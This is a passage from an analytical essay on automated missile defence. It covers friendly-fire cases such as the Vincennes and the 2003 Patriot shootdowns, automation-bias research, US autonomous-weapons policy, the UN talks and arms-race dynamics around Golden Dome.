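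Operators are supposed to catch such errors, but they may see only the display that contains them. They may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 10:17 an Iran Air Airbus left Bandar Abbas for Dubai with 290 people on board. The Iranian air force used the same airport.

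The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, soon detected the airliner and correctly recorded it as climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But a crew member also saw a military code associated with F-14 fighters. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the ship's transponder interrogator was probably still pointed at the airport and had picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner had left 27 minutes late, and another sailor who looked for the flight in a timetable missed it.

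The crew sent radio warnings and got no answer. Sailors then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up, although the recorded data show that it climbed throughout. Some later analyses suggest that a change of track numbers misled them. The data link between the ships had given the airliner a new number, and its old one had passed to another aircraft, which was descending. Captain Will Rogers had known of the possible threat for about 3 minutes 40 seconds when he decided to fire. Two missiles hit the airliner and killed everyone on board.

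Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed. He blamed stress and the crew's tendency to interpret what they saw as the attack they expected. That is a fair account of the radar, but it understates the designers' responsibility, because the large screens did not show altitude and sailors had to work out from changing numbers whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the displays, and the Navy began a research programme on decisions under stress. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families.

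Critics of automated weapons often cite the Vincennes, but the case also supports better software. The ship's computer had the aircraft's correct altitude and civilian code. A program that combined those with the flight's position in an air corridor could have flagged it as a probable airliner. Displays later improved, but in December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for a missile.

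### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas in the 2003 Iraq war. The batteries also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. Their display showed a missile heading straight for them. With about a minute to decide, they followed their rules for self-defence and fired.

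The British inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world. Narrower criteria, based on the weapons Iraq had, might have excluded the Tornado. The jet's transponder had probably lost power, with no warning to the aircrew. The battery was still waiting for its communications equipment, so it lacked the wider air picture that other units shared. Its crew had been trained on generic threats but not on how to spot a false alarm.

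The second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, was shot down on 2 April. Paul Scharre, a former US defence official who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, reconstructs the case in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado was shot down, Patriot crews had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. One battery's screen then showed an incoming ballistic missile, but the track was false, probably created by interference between radars. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", but the battery was in automatic firing mode, so the software fired two interceptors as soon as the launchers were ready. They hit the F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

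In the Tornado case, the software made a mistake and people approved it. In the F/A-18 case, the sensors produced a false target, and people removed the last barrier to firing without meaning to fire. An extra approval step would have given the crew in the F/A-18 case a chance to stop the shot, but the crew in the Tornado case already had that chance.

The Defense Science Board criticised the poor performance of IFF, the weak links between units and largely automatic operation in which crews learned to trust the software. Such automation would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 the batteries faced a few missiles in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, thought the crews had too little expertise to supervise the system. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he still considered crew training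 inadequate.

### Kuwait in March 2026

The loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026 at first looked like another failure of this kind. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived.

The Wall Street Journal's sources gave a different account, which Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026) relays. Kuwaiti forces were on high alert after several Iranian drones attacked. When the F-15s appeared on radar, a person or a system classified them as hostile, and the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired one missile at each of the three jets. The account rests on three people familiar with preliminary findings, and Reuters could not confirm it, according to Newsbomb's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος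 τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. Kuwait has 14 Patriot systems, so the early suspicion of a ground battery was reasonable. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) still described the incident as friendly fire, and reported that one of the pilots was shot down again, over Iran, about a month after the incident.

If the newspaper's sources are right, a person fired every missile, so the incident is poor evidence against automated firing. A software error could still have been involved if a computer in the ground network labelled the jets hostile. A controller's mistake would need different remedies, and the public accounts do not show which of the two occurred.

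Air defences in Kuwait had made the opposite mistake a day earlier, when they failed to stop an Iranian jet-powered Shahed drone that hit Port Shuaiba on 1 March and killed six American soldiers, according to Arab Times' *Iran's Shahed Drone Killed 6 US Soldiers in Kuwait After Evading Defenses* (2026). Radar did not detect the drone, and no alarm sounded. Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026) reports that the Army's investigation blamed nobody and concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties. A survivor, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has asked Congress for an independent inquiry.

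A defence that waits for proof before firing usually hits fewer friendly aircraft but lets more drones through to the soldiers on the ground. Better sensors and classifiers can reduce both kinds of mistake, which is the best reason to want AI in this part of the system. But a classifier could not have helped at Port Shuaiba without a radar return to classify.

### Experiments on automation bias

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that warned them of problems, while the rest relied on gauges alone. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were always right and that the aid, though very reliable, could make mistakes. Users of the aid noticed only 59% of the problems it failed to report, while people without an aid noticed 97%. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted,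 its users followed it 65% of the time.

Students are not missile crews, but professionals make similar mistakes. Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that 25 airline pilots in a simulator missed about 55% of the automation failures. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed studies of software that advises doctors and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, a much smaller effect than in the students' experiment.

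The experiment closest to air defence is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, then offered some of them advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. Short training might therefore lead a crew to trust the machine without teaching them when to doubt it. The participants were answering a survey under no threat of attack, so the results are weaker evidence of how strong the bias would be in battle.

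These results suggest that a supervisor will catch far fewer errors than an organisation chart implies, though they don't prove that removing the aid would be safer. In the students' experiment, people with an aid did worse when it failed, but a missile crew without one might be overwhelmed.

### What a supervisor can check in 10 or 90 seconds

A boost-phase defence against a solid-fuelled missile leaves an operator roughly ten seconds for judgement. In that time, the operator can read an alert and perhaps compare it with one other fact, such as whether a foreign government has announced a space launch from that site. Software can make the same comparison in a fraction of a second. The operator adds something only by having information the software lacks, for instance that engineers are running a test on the warning network.

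With 90 seconds for a single target, a trained crew has time to get data from a second radar station, interrogate an aircraft again, check the flight plans or call the airspace controllers. Extra time is useful only if it brings in independent information. The Tornado's crew died even though the battery had about a minute, because it lacked the connections for some of those checks. Captain Rogers had more than twice as long and still fired at the wrong target.

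Suppose a defence labels 100 objects as missiles, but five are friendly aircraft. Without supervision, it would fire at all five. A supervisor who watches the same display and catches errors as often as Skitka's students did, 35% of the time, would reduce that to 3.25 on average. A separate check that recognised 90% of the aircraft would reduce it to 0.5. But if waiting for the check made the defence miss its chance to fire at 5% of the 95 real missiles, almost five more missiles would get through. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on what the missiles carry and what they are aimed at.

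A better arrangement is to allow automatic fire only at heights where there can't be friendly or civilian aircraft. Airliners cruise at about 12 km, so a fixed rule that allowed automatic fire only at objects above 30 km would keep the software from firing automatically at any aircraft whose height it had measured correctly. The rule requires no AI. It would not have saved Iran Air 655 or the Tornado, because people decided to fire at them. It might not have saved the F/A-18 in 2003 either, because the battery fired at a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. To prevent that kind of error, the defence would also need a second sensor to confirm that the target exists. The rule also wouldn't help against drones and cruise missiles, which fly at the same heights as aircraft.

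### Is a mistake in space low risk?

Emil Michael's claim that autonomous fire is low risk in space assumes that the defence has identified the target correctly.

Space contains fewer bystanders than the sky over Kuwait. Satellites follow predictable orbits, and the US military keeps a catalogue of them, so software can block a shot at any object whose path matches a known satellite's. The danger is greater during launch. Space agencies and companies made more than 300 orbital launches in 2025. A few carried people, including Chinese astronauts launched from Jiuquan, less than 700 km from the missile silos near Hami. China's Kuaizhou rockets carry satellites, but they burn solid fuel and launch from a truck, much like a mobile ICBM.

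Imagine a boost-phase defence that mistakes one space launch in 10,000 for an attack and fires without asking anyone. With 300 launches a year, the chance of at least one wrong shot in 20 years is

1 - (1 - 0.0001)^6000 ≈ 45%

If a fixed list of spaceports and announced launches ruled out all but ten of those rockets a year as targets, the chance would fall to about 2%. Making the classifier 30 times more accurate would have the same effect. An attacker might try to exploit the list by launching missiles from a spaceport, but could hardly hide a large force there.

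Test missiles are hard to exclude as targets. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, but North Korea often gives no warning of its tests. It usually fires long-range missiles almost straight up so that they land in the nearby sea. A boost-phase interceptor has to launch before the missile's engines stop, while the missile's final path is still uncertain, so it could destroy a test missile that was never going to hit anyone.

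Even a correct shot can endanger people on the ground. Destroying the booster may leave the warhead intact, and the warhead will then land short of its target, possibly in another country.

The debris risk depends on altitude. A missile in flight has not reached orbit, so most of its fragments fall back within the hour. Pieces of an orbiting interceptor can stay up longer, though at 200 km drag from the thin air usually brings them down within days or weeks. Hitting a satellite by mistake at 800 km would be much worse. In a 2007 test, China destroyed one of its own satellites at about that height, which produced more than 3,000 trackable pieces, many of them still in orbit.

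Debris is a fairly minor risk at low altitude, but mistakenly destroying a crewed Chinese rocket would be among the worst errors a missile defence could make.

### General models and narrow systems

Anthropic said it objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's leading models are not reliable enough to run them. The best test of that claim would be to run a general model on real radar and infrared data, but published benchmarks give some indirect evidence.

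Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) report in *Humanity's First Exam* that leading models do worse on easy questions when they have to be right every time, and that most of their mistakes are visual. If a model identified each object correctly 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 12 objects in a raid right only 69% of the time. Inconsistency also makes a successful test less informative, because a model that classifies a track correctly in a test may classify almost the same track differently in battle.

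*HumanSightBench* (2026) also finds consistent weaknesses in AI models' perception. Its 2,876 questions cover seven kinds of visual task that people do easily, including following objects as they move. But in *FlowBench* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning, two models scored higher than people on questions about which objects lie near another, or how many do. GPT-6 Astra answered 85.6% correctly and Claude Fable 5.1 answered 80.6%, compared with 71.3% for people. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only indicative.

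The human errors in *FlowBench* are directly relevant to supervision. After something in the scene moved, people answered 84% of questions correctly when the answer stayed the same, but only 68.5% when it changed. When the movement changed which object was closer, they scored 54%, and every wrong answer would have been correct before the movement, because they had failed to update their picture of the scene. The sailors on the Vincennes had a similar problem under far more stress. A general model that pointed out contradictions between the crew's reports and the radar data might have helped.

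A narrow system has practical advantages for the firing decision itself. It accepts a fixed set of measurements and returns one of a few labels, so engineers can run millions of simulated tracks through it, measure how often it confuses a jet with a missile, and freeze it after testing. A general model accepts almost any input, so testers can cover only a tiny part of what it might encounter, and developers replace these models every few months. Narrow systems still fail on objects their designers did not expect, as the Patriot's criteria did in 2003. A general model might recognise from a news report or flight plan that the situation was unusual, which would be useful before a battle or as a warning to the crew, but not for deciding whether to fire.

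A reliable system must also withstand attacks on its software. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help, in a test with no active defenders. Designers of a networked missile defence should therefore assume that rivals will have capable automated intruders. An intruder that changed a track's label or disabled the friendly-aircraft codes might make the defence fire at its own side.

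### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the directive maintains that a human operator has always been in the loop. But the directive's text supports the Congressional Research Service's (2026) different reading, that a person can exercise the required judgement by assessing the situation and deciding to switch the weapon on, after which the weapon may choose its own targets.

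Autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice, before formal development and before fielding. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff make each decision. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three who approve development.

The senior review has an important exemption for missile defence. It does not apply to supervised systems that select and engage objects, rather than people, in local defence of staffed installations, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A Patriot battery guarding an air base in automatic mode clearly qualifies. The interceptors can be located elsewhere, as long as they are part of a networked defence of the installation.

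Orbital interceptors that protect a whole continent can hardly be called local defence of an installation, so they would probably need both approvals if they can choose targets themselves. General Guetlein's plan for a command system that becomes more automated as a threat accelerates does not avoid the review, because the directive applies the same requirement to weapons that can switch between choosing targets themselves and leaving the choice to a person. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, but a law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

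Exempt systems still have to pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A system that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask the operator. Changes to its software require new testing. These requirements are demanding for a classifier that engineers want to retrain whenever a rival changes its decoys. A large enough change to an approved weapon's algorithms, or to the countermeasures it is expected to face, also triggers another senior review. Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies these rules. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that the Pentagon said it could not discuss the reviews of particular weapons.

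On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls on the military to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to use commercial and open-source AI. It also requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, and calls for standard testing methods and an AI test range. Rapid deployment is compatible with reliable AI if the Pentagon pays for faster testing, but much less so if it saves time by testing less.

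A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Pentagon about the risk of friendly fire, warning that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allies or civilians so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces (Gallego, 2026). The incident in Kuwait shows that allied forces can mistake one another's aircraft for the enemy's even without such a trick. For a defence that relies on radars and launchers in other countries, losing a base could be more damaging than losing the interceptors it fired by mistake.

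Other changes point towards more autonomy. The military's targeting doctrine, revised in April, describes a future role for AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and suggests that fully autonomous systems may become necessary, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*. A Pentagon official nevertheless told journalists that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. A separate memorandum, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, speeds up approval of weapons against drones. It bars the services from repeating a safety review of a system in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. That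 is sensible for a gun or a laser, but if the system uses trained software, somebody has to decide whether each update is a material change.

The Pentagon may lack the staff to make many such judgements. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials from ten of the more than 300 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that teaches those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The monitoring answers are the most worrying, because some projects were at an early stage and identifying a risk is often a sign of good engineering.

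CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes treating the software that connects sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. That would suit Golden Dome, where a dangerous mistake could start in a shared classifier even if every radar and launcher had passed its own review. Congress is also working on rules. A Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

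### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban. The United States does not, and argues that automated targeting can reduce harm to civilians.

Defences that target only missiles are an awkward case for these talks. Delegates have worked from a functional description, roughly a weapon that can select and engage a target without human intervention, and an automatic Patriot battery fits it even when every target is a missile. But the moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill a person hardly applies to shooting down a missile, which has no one aboard. The approach that the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed since 2021 suits missile defence better. It would ban autonomous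 weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and set limits on the rest, including on where they operate, what they may target and how people supervise them. A missile defence could satisfy those limits if it reliably distinguished missiles from aircraft.

*The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (UNN, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries got several provisions deleted from the draft text, including a requirement that a person verify a target chosen by AI before a strike. Without an exemption for interceptors, that requirement would have ruled out the automatic modes that ships and air-defence batteries already use against saturation attacks. Missile defence is therefore a fair reason to exempt interceptors, but not to drop the requirement for strikes on buildings or people.

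The delegations also removed wording that required systems to operate "predictably" and "reliably". Missile defence does not justify that change, because when there is no time to consult a person before firing, avoiding an airliner depends on the battery's own reliability.

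## How rival states respond to a better shield

A missile defence that never fired at the wrong target could still leave a country no safer if its rivals responded by building more missiles. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. One state protects itself, another feels less secure and arms in response, and both may end up worse off even if neither intends harm. An interceptor that can destroy an attacking missile can also destroy a retaliating one, so a country that relies on the threat of retaliation has to worry about a rival's shield, whatever the rival says it is for. Its leaders have to plan for future governments in Washington even if they trust the present one, because new missiles take years to build.

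### A simple model of the response

Suppose a rival's leaders believe they can deter an attack only if 100 of their nuclear warheads would get through. If the shield stops a share *s* of the warheads, they need

100 / (1 - *s*)

The table also shows what happens if the rival can deliver 50 of the 100 by a route the shield doesn't cover, such as a nuclear torpedo.

| Share stopped | Warheads needed if all face the shield | Warheads needed if 50 go around it |
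|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 150 |
| 80% | 500 | 300 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 550 |
| 95% | 2,000 | 1,050 |

The number of warheads a rival needs grows faster than the shield improves. To get 100 warheads through, the rival needs 800 more when the interception rate rises from 50% to 90%, and another 1,000 when it rises from 90% to 95%.

Whether the rival can keep up depends on the cost-exchange ratio. At $20 million for an ICBM with one warhead, 800 more would cost $16 billion, while firing four GMD interceptors at each would cost the United States $224 billion. At that ratio of 14 to 1, the rival's obvious response is to build more missiles. If AI pushed the ratio below 1, a rival with the same budget could not keep up and would have a stronger reason to negotiate or to look for a way around the shield. A rival that could send all 100 warheads around the shield would not need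 to enlarge its arsenal, however good the shield became.

The formula assumes that the shield stops the same share of any attack, but a real shield has a limited stock of interceptors. Suppose a defence has 1,000 interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.7, and spreads them as evenly as it can across the incoming warheads. A rival would need about 610 warheads to get 100 through. If AI raised the kill probability to 0.85, the rival would need about 820, so it could cancel the improvement by adding 210 warheads, for about $4.2 billion.

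The race will stop on its own only if both governments can get what they want. A defender content to stop 90% of warheads and a rival that wants 100 to arrive can both be satisfied if the rival launches 1,000. If the defender wants no more than ten to arrive, no number satisfies both, and they will go on building until one of them runs out of money or changes its aim. Trump's promise of protection "close to 100%" points towards the second case. General Guetlein's first stage, which is meant to stop attacks by rogue states and decapitation strikes, points that way much less.

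### The first anti-missile race

In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to surround Moscow with nuclear-armed interceptors. The United States worked on its own interceptors and learned to put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, justified the multiple warheads partly as insurance against a bigger Soviet shield. Some of the alarm was mistaken. American analysts argued for years about whether a Soviet network near Tallinn, in Estonia, was a second anti-missile system, but it was designed to shoot down aircraft.

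Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, count multiple warheads and better defences among the developments that made deterrence unstable and led the United States and the Soviet Union to arms control. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty also banned nationwide defences and anti-missile systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow. The United States opened one in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it the next year.

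The two sides kept adding warheads after the treaty ended their race to build shields. The American stock of strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, mainly because of multiple-warhead missiles, although the treaty had removed the large Soviet shield those missiles were meant to overcome. The armed forces evidently wanted them for other reasons too, such as hitting more targets with each missile.

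Britain's reaction fits the model better. Its submarine force was so small that even 100 interceptors around Moscow threatened its deterrent. Britain spent about £1 billion on an upgrade called Chevaline, which replaced one of the three warheads on each missile with decoys to make it harder for the defence to identify the real warheads.

### Russia after the ABM Treaty

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002 to build defences against countries such as North Korea. A day later, Russia announced that it no longer felt bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on ICBMs but had never come into force. According to the figures in *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), Russia's ICBMs now carry 1,092 warheads, 1,012 of them on missiles of the kind START II would have banned. START II might have failed anyway, since many Russian officials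 disliked it for reasons unrelated to missile defence.

Russia's deployed arsenal nevertheless shrank in the years after 2002, under two later treaties. This is consistent with the model, because GMD could stop only about ten warheads and Russia had thousands. The period after 2002 therefore provides little evidence of how Russia would respond to a shield that could stop a large share of its warheads.

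In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin unveiled six new weapons and presented them as a reply to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They included the heavy Sarmat missile, the Avangard glider, a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon and a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik.

The dates only partly support Putin's account. Soviet engineers started work on a gliding warhead in the 1980s with Reagan's planned shield in mind. Sarmat replaces a version of the SS-18 that entered service in 1988, and any Russian government that wanted to keep heavy missiles would have needed a replacement by now. Poseidon and Burevestnik are better evidence that Russia is responding to missile defence. Russia already had cheaper ways to hit an undefended country, so it is hard to see why it would pay for either weapon if it had no worries about a shield.

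Russia's new weapons are also much more ordinary than the speech suggested. It has fielded 12 Avangards since 2019, about 1% of its ICBM warheads, compared with 204 launchers for the Yars, a ballistic missile of traditional design that it began deploying in 2010. *Signal and Substance*, by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, describes repeated test failures and unverified claims for Sarmat, Poseidon and Burevestnik.

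Sarmat passed a test on 12 May 2026, and Russia then planned to deploy it by the end of the year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*. IntelliNews' *Russia deploys Poseidon nuclear torpedoes and Satan II ICBMs* reports that Western analysts still question Sarmat's production rate and reliability.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that the share of modern weapons in Russia's nuclear forces fell from 95% to 92% in 2025, which did not seem to trouble Putin. He was more interested in Poseidon, Burevestnik and the new medium-range missile Oreshnik. If he mainly wanted to saturate an American shield, he would probably have put the regular missile force first. He seems instead to be looking for ways around a shield, and to like weapons that make headlines.

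### China's silos

China has built far more since 2020 than Russia has. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads, compared with the Pentagon's figure for 2020 in the low 200s. In March 2020 China began digging three fields with 320 silos for solid-fuelled ICBMs, and it is adding 30 silos elsewhere for liquid-fuelled ones. The Pentagon believes China has loaded more than 100 of the new silos, although Kristensen and colleagues could not find widespread loading in commercial satellite images.

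Chinese officials say the country keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum it needs, does not take part in any arms race and would never use nuclear weapons first. They have never said how large that minimum is, and they have barely acknowledged its missile silo fields.

China started digging its new missile silo fields almost five years before Trump ordered Golden Dome. The fields lie deeper inland than nearly all its other ICBM bases, out of reach of American conventional cruise missiles, which suggests that China was at least as worried about losing its missiles on the ground as about having them intercepted. It has also put early-warning satellites into orbit, probably five by early 2025, and its missile forces practise launching on warning. The Pentagon takes this as a sign that China intends to adopt launch on warning as its regular posture. Kristensen and colleagues are less sure, and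 point out that the United States and Russia have long had the same capability.

Some Chinese programmes aim to get past missile defences. China has flown a weapon that enters a partial orbit before descending, which lets it approach from directions that American radars cover poorly. Erickson (2025) explains in *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM* that manoeuvring payloads can fly lower than ordinary warheads and exploit gaps between radars and interceptors, though they lose some speed near the target. The head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in April 2026 that China wants such systems partly "to complicate U.S. defenses" (The Washington Times, 2026).

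### Reactions to Golden Dome

China and Russia called Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing" in the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), issued in Moscow on 8 May. They accused the United States of rejecting the link between offensive and defensive weapons. The ABM Treaty rested on this link, the idea that neither side will limit its missiles while the other builds an unlimited shield. They also described a scenario in which a country strikes first and then uses its defences to stop a much weakened retaliation.

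A year later, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Beijing and repeated the charge. Reuters' *US 'Golden Dome' plan is threat to stability, say China and Russia* (2026) quotes them as calling the project "an obvious threat to strategic stability". They also blamed Washington for letting New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expire in February 2026 with no replacement. Russia supported China's refusal to join future talks. China in turn endorsed a freeze at New START's ceilings, according to OSW, a Polish think tank. This required no concession from China, because the ceilings had never applied to it.

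Russia and China both have missile defences of their own. Russia still operates the system around Moscow. China has openly tested interceptors since 2010, according to MacDonald and Ferguson's *Understanding the Dragon Shield*. In 2025 it deployed the HQ-29, a road-mobile system that can intercept missiles in midcourse. In *What can the Iran war tell China about missile interception?*, Liu (2026) reports that a Chinese military magazine judged the country's ground- and sea-based defences insufficient and called for interceptors carried by aircraft, which could hit missiles soon after launch.

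A defence of one city threatens America's ability to retaliate much less than thousands of interceptors in orbit would threaten China's. The complaints about Golden Dome can therefore still be sincere, but they will become harder to believe if China starts to defend its whole territory.

Russia and China have said much less about military AI. In 2025 they agreed that they should cooperate more on it, with each other and in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Russia has since helped the United States remove the human-verification requirement from the draft text of those talks. Russia therefore apparently does not want strict limits on the software an American shield might use, even though it opposes an unlimited shield.

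### Would they have built up anyway?

Supporters of Golden Dome argue that rivals' build-ups came first. The Atlantic Council presents the shield as a response to Russian, Chinese and North Korean weapons that already exist or are on the way. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* notes that the United States never built the shield Reagan wanted. The country has no boost-phase defence and very little that could stop advanced Russian or Chinese missiles. Supporters argue that rivals built up their arsenals despite this restraint, so ending it can hardly be the cause.

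The dates of the silo fields and of Sarmat's predecessor support this, as does the kind of missile China has been buying. China had 550 DF-26s by the end of 2025, 50 more than a year earlier, and they lack the range to reach the American mainland. China would want them for a war over Taiwan whether or not Golden Dome existed. Its nuclear build-up has not visibly accelerated in response either. The Pentagon thought China's warhead stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024, and Kristensen and colleagues put it at about 620 in mid-2026.

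The argument has two problems. First, governments plan for the shield they expect as well as the one that already exists. In January 2019, over a year before China began digging, Trump had said the United States would aim to destroy any missile launched at it from anywhere. A cautious Chinese planner could have taken that seriously even though GMD had only 44 interceptors. Second, the lack of acceleration since 2025 is weak evidence, because a decision to build more warheads would take years to show up. China's existing plutonium is probably enough for about 1,000 warheads, so a rush to produce more would be an early sign of a larger response.

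Even if rival states would have built up their arsenals anyway, a better shield could lead them to build more missiles or to favour weapons it handles badly. Army Recognition's *Missile threats against the U.S. to quintuple by 2035* reports that American intelligence expects rival arsenals to grow from over 3,000 missiles to over 16,000 by 2035, which supports the case for some defence. The evidence so far suggests that American defences have influenced the kinds of weapon Russia and China develop more than the number. But those defences were small, and the number of missiles would probably matter more against a large one.

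### A race in missiles and a race in AI

Missile races are slow and fairly easy to watch. Independent researchers found China's silo fields in commercial satellite pictures, counted the silos and measured their spacing. AI advances much faster, mostly inside private companies where satellites can't see it, so rivals have to act on what they believe about each other.

Karl Mueller, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks beliefs about what AI can do matter more for stability than the technology itself. One of the four capabilities he says enthusiasts expect from advanced AI is a defence against large-scale nuclear attack. James Fearon argues in the same collection that AI won't provide this, because nobody could test such a defence under real conditions and a rival could use decoys or deliver its warheads another way. But a Chinese planner may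 not want to risk the country's deterrent by assuming Fearon is right.

A mistaken belief about AI could speed up both the nuclear arms race and the race to develop AI. Suppose the same planner thinks the American shield will stop 50% of China's warheads, but that a lead in AI might raise that to 90% within ten years. Silos and plutonium take years to produce, so China has to decide now. It builds 1,000 warheads so that 100 would get through even the better shield. If the AI then disappoints and the shield still stops only 50%, 500 could get through, five times as many as China wanted. American officials would see a force that seemed to justify a better shield. China would also have good reason to speed up its own AI, to design decoys and to avoid falling further behind, and Americans would cite that as proof that they had to go faster.

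*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes two further effects. A state that fears for its ability to retaliate is more likely to accept risky automation in its nuclear forces. And if one side gains, or seems to gain, a large conventional advantage from automation, the weaker side may rely more on nuclear weapons. These predictions are theoretical and predate today's general models, but they don't depend on how any particular system works.

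Mueller also worries that a state convinced it is losing might try to stop its rival's AI programme through sabotage, cyberattack or missile strikes on data centres. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to oversell what its AI can do, but concedes that the government has little control over this because companies have strong financial reasons to exaggerate. The advice would also be awkward for Golden Dome's supporters, whose case for deterrence relies on making attackers doubt that their missiles would get through.

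### Limits on interceptors

A cap on interceptors would limit a shield without anyone having to inspect its software. If the United States could have only 200 interceptors able to stop ICBMs, each with one kill vehicle, they could destroy at most 200 warheads, even with perfect AI. A rival that wanted 100 warheads to get through would need at most 300. The 200 interceptors would still allow four shots at each of North Korea's projected 50 ICBMs.

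Satellites can count silos and large radars, as they did under the ABM Treaty. American intelligence also used them to spot the most serious violation in 1983, a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that Moscow later admitted was illegal. Interceptors on ships and trucks are harder to count. In November 2020 an American destroyer shot down a target that imitated an ICBM, using an SM-3 Block IIA fired from launch tubes that can also hold other missiles. A treaty would have to cover such interceptors while leaving the United States free to buy thousands of Patriots for regional wars. In 1997 American and Russian negotiators tried to make that distinction by banning tests of regional interceptors against targets faster than 5 km/s, but the agreement never took effect.

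The United States would have to abandon the most ambitious part of Trump's order, the defence against Russia and China, but it could keep most of Guetlein's first stage. Russia and China would have to limit their own interceptors. The United States would almost certainly demand limits on their missiles too, and China would then have to disclose the size of its arsenal, which it has always kept secret.

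### A ban on weapons in orbit

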